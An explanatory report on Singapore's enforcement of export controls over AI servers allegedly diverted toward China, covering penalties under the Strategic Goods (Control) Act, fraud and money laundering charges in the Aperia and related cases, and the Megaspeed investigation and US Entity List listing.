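Media reports later in November claimed that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to several South-east Asian countries, including Singapore. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said on 27 November that Singapore had not confirmed this (Lim, 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*), and the reports remain unconfirmed. A complete halt would go further than the American rule, which requires licences but does not ban shipments outright. A company might still halt shipments while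 it waits for licences or works out which customers are exempt.

Gan also said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring, but was still studying what form the measures would take. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation with the new rules. The Business Times' *US 'impressed' with Singapore's export control cooperation* (2026) quotes him as wanting Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had described Singapore as a diversion risk. Helberg's message was warmer, but he did not announce an exemption for Singapore companies.

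### The argument over enforcing US controls

In January 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Republican and Democrat on the US House select committee on China, argued that countries like Singapore should face strict US licensing unless they were willing to crack down on transhipment to China. BIS has now imposed the licensing, and it has kept up the pressure by warning about countries that tolerate evasion.

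There is a good practical argument for a stronger Singapore control, because Singapore's officers can open a container at the port, while American officials need Singapore's cooperation to inspect anything there. Enforcement under the present law also depends heavily on someone making a false declaration, since a trader who truthfully declares an unlisted AI server can usually send it to China without a strategic goods permit.

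Wong replied that Singapore enforces its own laws, helps with American checks and acts against companies that use the country to circumvent controls. Gan added that Singapore cannot investigate in other countries, so it needs foreign governments to share what they know about activities there. Singapore also has a diplomatic reason for caution, although neither of them spelled it out in these remarks. If it enforced American restrictions on China, it would find it harder to refuse a Chinese request to enforce restrictions on the United States.

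These replies are stronger against enforcing US law than against Singapore introducing its own chip permit. Malaysia has introduced such a permit, and Singapore's minister could add AI chips to the control list by order. Customs could then decide applications by Singapore's criteria, and might approve some sales that the US government would refuse. This would depart from Singapore's policy of following multilateral lists and create more paperwork for legitimate traders.

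A permit would also miss much of the trade that worries the United States. Tham reports, using 2025 figures, that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Wong said the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. An export permit could not stop a server that travels directly from Taiwan to its buyer, or one that stays in a Singapore data centre and serves Chinese customers over the internet. It would help most with servers that physically leave Singapore, because the exporter would have to identify the end-user before loading and Customs would have a reason to refuse.

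## How Singapore prosecutes the diversion of AI servers

The Act makes it an offence to move listed goods without a permit or to lie when applying for one. But the charges Singapore has announced in its AI server investigation all come from other laws, mainly the Penal Code offence of fraud by false representation. Prosecutors accuse the buyers of lying to the companies that sold them the servers. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

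### Offences and penalties under the Act

The table uses the text on Singapore Statutes Online, except for section 30, which is taken from a quotation in Legal Wires. The prison terms and fines are maximums, and a court can impose both.

| Offence | Section | Fine | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving listed goods without a permit, first conviction | 5 | S$100,000 or three times the goods' value, whichever is greater | 2 years |
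| The same offence, later convictions | 5 | S$200,000 or four times the value, whichever is greater | 3 years |
| Giving false or misleading information in a permit application, or to an officer who demands information | 30 | S$50,000 | 12 months |
| Breaching a condition of a permit or registration | 9 | S$50,000 | 12 months |
| Withholding information or documents from an officer | 11 | S$10,000 | 6 months |

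For AI servers, the value of the goods will usually determine the maximum fine. A trader who exported ten listed servers worth S$400,000 each without a permit could face a fine of up to S$12 million on a first conviction.

Section 5 also applies to goods under the catch-all control. A shipper accused of ignoring reasonable grounds for suspicion has a defence if they made all reasonable inquiries and were satisfied that the goods were not for a use the control covers. For listed goods, the section contains no such defence and does not mention whether the shipper knew the goods were listed. Careless classification is therefore risky even if the trader meant no harm.

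A wrong product code in a permit application could count as false information under section 30, although the sections in the table do not mention wrong codes separately. If the permit then does not cover the goods the trader ships, the trader may also have broken section 5. For some offences, Customs can accept a payment of up to S$10,000 instead of prosecuting, according to Singapore Customs' *Enforcement*.

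In an early case, Singapore prosecuted World Freight, a cargo forwarder. AFP's *Singapore firm fined over attempted missile export to Iran* reports that customs officers intercepted military electronic connectors on their way from Switzerland to Iran. The company pleaded guilty and was fined US$14,500. This appears to be the connector case that Customs describes without naming the company.

A later case is closer to the AI server cases because it also involved a lie to the supplier. According to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Singapore decisions highlight sanctions and export controls enforcement* (2024), the Singapore company Hydronav bought a sonar system for mapping the seafloor and sold it to a buyer in Myanmar. Norway, where the system came from, had twice refused applications that named a Myanmar end-user. Hydronav's sales manager then named an Indonesian company. He and a director also told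 the supplier that this company was the end-user, and later used a false police report to convince the supplier that someone had stolen the system in Indonesia.

The court fined Hydronav more than S$1.1 million for exporting strategic goods without permits. It fined the two men S$35,000 and S$45,000, each for one export offence under the Act and one count of conspiring to cheat the supplier. Prosecutors can therefore combine export and cheating charges.

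### Why the AI server charges come from other laws

On 26 February 2025 the police and Singapore Customs raided 22 locations and arrested nine people in an investigation of 22 individuals and companies. The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Customs was also investigating possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. The police statement does not mention the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, and no charge under it appears in the later announcements up to 6 December 2026.

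The servers may have been listed as strategic goods even though prosecutors have not brought a charge under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The police have not said how the servers are classified or which chips they contained. The exporters may have had permits, or prosecutors may have found the fraud easier to prove. Prosecutors could also add charges later.

*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the investigation followed an anonymous tip-off. Officials said that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to companies in Singapore before leaving for Malaysia. The authorities thought the servers most likely contained items subject to US export controls.

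### How the fraud charge works

The offence is in section 424B of the Penal Code, which Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B* reproduces. The definition of a false representation is in the section before it, in eGazette's *Penal Code 1871*. Applied to a server purchase, prosecutors have to prove four things:

1. The buyer made a statement to the supplier, for example that the buyer would be the end-user.
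2. The statement was untrue or misleading.
3. The buyer knew that it was, or might be, untrue or misleading.
4. The buyer made it fraudulently or dishonestly.

The alleged victim is the supplier. Server makers ask who the end-user is partly because selling to the wrong one can break US law. But prosecutors in Singapore do not have to prove that the sale needed a US licence or that anyone broke US law. Singapore can therefore punish a lie told to get around American controls without enforcing those controls, as Circular 01/2025 promised.

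The charge is also easier to prove than cheating, the offence in the Hydronav case, in one respect. For cheating, prosecutors must show that the deception led the victim to hand over property or do something else that it otherwise would not have done. Section 424B applies whether or not the false statement was material, so it should not matter if the supplier would have sold the servers anyway.

Dishonesty may be harder to prove. A defendant could argue that a supplier who received the full price lost nothing. Prosecutors could reply that the buyer used the lie to get servers it could not have bought honestly, and that the lie exposed the supplier to penalties in the United States.

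The timing of a resale could also matter. A company that planned to use its servers but resold them a year later because business was bad did not lie when it ordered them. A resale contract signed before the order would be much stronger evidence of a lie than the resale alone.

An individual can receive up to 20 years in prison for each charge under section 424B, ten times the maximum for a first offence of exporting listed goods without a permit. The maximum for basic cheating is three years, or ten if the offender dishonestly induces someone to deliver property. A court can only fine a company. These are upper limits, so they are a poor guide to the sentence a court would choose.

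### The Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life cases

The main case concerns three companies known together as the Aperia Group: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). Prosecutors charged Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aperia International's chief executive, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales, on 27 February 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025) reports that prosecutors added charges on 6 March. By then the charges named two suppliers, Dell and Super Micro, according to The Exchange Asia's *Three Men Facing Nvidia Chip Fraud Charges Receive Additional Charges*.

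Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer, was charged on 2 April 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) accuses her of conspiring with Wei and Woon to falsely tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end-user of servers.

In July 2026, prosecutors charged companies in the case for the first time. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) lists Dell, Super Micro and Asus as the alleged victims. The police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three executives told these suppliers that one of the Aperia companies would be the end-user. Lim and Woon each face eight such charges, Wei faces similar ones, and the three companies face eight in total.

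The executives also face money laundering charges, under a 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of serious crime:

- Lim and Woon each face one charge, for receiving about S$1.2 million in personal bank accounts. The police say about S$1 million of this came from crime.
- Wei faces two charges over about S$5.8 million in his accounts, of which about S$3.2 million allegedly came from crime.
- Wei faces a third charge over the purchase of a house for about S$55 million, allegedly with about S$38 million from crime.

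The police have prohibited the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. Each money laundering charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

The third man charged in February 2025, Li Ming, allegedly controlled a different company, Luxuriate Your Life. He and the company each face two fraud charges over statements to Super Micro in November 2023. The company allegedly lied that it would keep the servers and lease them to others, and Li allegedly posed as its employee. He faces three other charges: fraudulent trading, helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and abetting a director's failure to exercise reasonable diligence.

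The four accused had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026 and were due at a pre-trial conference that Friday, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). No conviction has been reported since.

### The buyers of 917 servers

The police announced charges against one more person and two more companies on 13 November 2026 in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026). The companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global 35. Shi Bingzhe, who was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer, faces 41 charges for allegedly consenting to the companies' offences.

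Shi and the two companies are charged with money laundering. Prosecutors treat the servers themselves as the benefits of Aperia International's alleged fraud, and argue that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe this. They do not accuse Shi or the two companies of lying to Dell or any other supplier. If Aperia International did not commit the fraud, the money laundering charges should fail.

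If the charges succeed, buying a server from a local reseller could be a serious crime even if the buyer never exports it. The buyer could be at risk if, for example, the reseller had told the manufacturer that it was keeping the servers. The offence would not depend on whether the server was on the control list or had an export permit.

For each charge, Shi could receive up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. Each company could receive a fine of up to S$1 million per charge or twice the value of the alleged benefits, whichever is greater. Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, puts the purchases at more than US$100 million, an average of about US$2.4 million per transaction. If that is right, a company's maximum fine for a typical charge would be well above S$1 million.

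All three defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The latest charges bring the total charged to five people and six companies (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026).

### Megaspeed and the evidence abroad

The investigation that began in February 2025 also covers Megaspeed, the data centre company that BIS inspected in June of that year. Prosecutors have not charged it. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

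The police could not settle this with documents in Singapore alone, and also needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. For example, they might have to match a manufacturer's serial numbers with machines in a Malaysian data centre, then trace any that were missing.

Prosecutors may need less evidence from abroad to prove the Aperia charges. If Aperia International told Dell that it would be the end-user of certain servers but had already agreed to sell them to another Singapore company, the contracts and emails could prove that it lied. Prosecutors would not have to establish where the servers ended up. But the police have not disclosed what evidence they have.

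In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences connected with the possible false declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned the passport they had impounded in June 2025, and barred her from coming back to Singapore. She left on 26 February.

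The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began, so even good evidence from abroad might not be enough to bring them to trial.

### Singapore's and the United States' accounts

Singapore attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of American help. The ministry says Super Micro, the US server maker, gave the police limited cooperation. Singapore officials asked the US authorities for help with the company on 7 July 2025, and from September they repeated the request several times to the Department of Justice and the FBI. By November 2026 they had received only limited information or assistance. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said of this help on 24 November, "Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

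In a joint statement covered in The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026), the US Commerce and Justice departments say the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June.

The American and Singaporean accounts of that month's inspection differ slightly. The American agencies describe a joint check by US and Singapore officials, who interviewed Huang. Singapore's ministry says BIS carried out the check, and that the police interviewed Huang the same day for their own investigation. It adds that Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed through this visit. If both accounts are right, the two countries investigated the same company for about four months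 without Singapore knowing of the US investigation.

Both accounts can be true, since officials can work together on one inspection and still be slow to share company records afterwards. The requests and replies are not public, so it is hard to judge how much the missing help mattered. Records from Super Micro might have shown what the buyers told the company, but probably not where the servers went after Malaysia.

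Malaysian records may be just as important. *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry says it has never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and is reviewing whether anyone improperly re-exported AI chips. If servers left Malaysia before its permit rule began in July 2025, there may be no permit application to show who received them.

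### The US Entity List

On 23 November 2026, without waiting for a prosecution, the US Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a US licence to receive certain goods. Three of the seven are in Singapore: Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

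The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, so it is much wider than the November rule on advanced chips. Officials will normally refuse applications. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips. Officials do not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. Megaspeed maintains that it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

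The US government can therefore restrict a company because of a risk, while a Singapore prosecutor has to prove an offence in court. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that both countries' investigations are still open.
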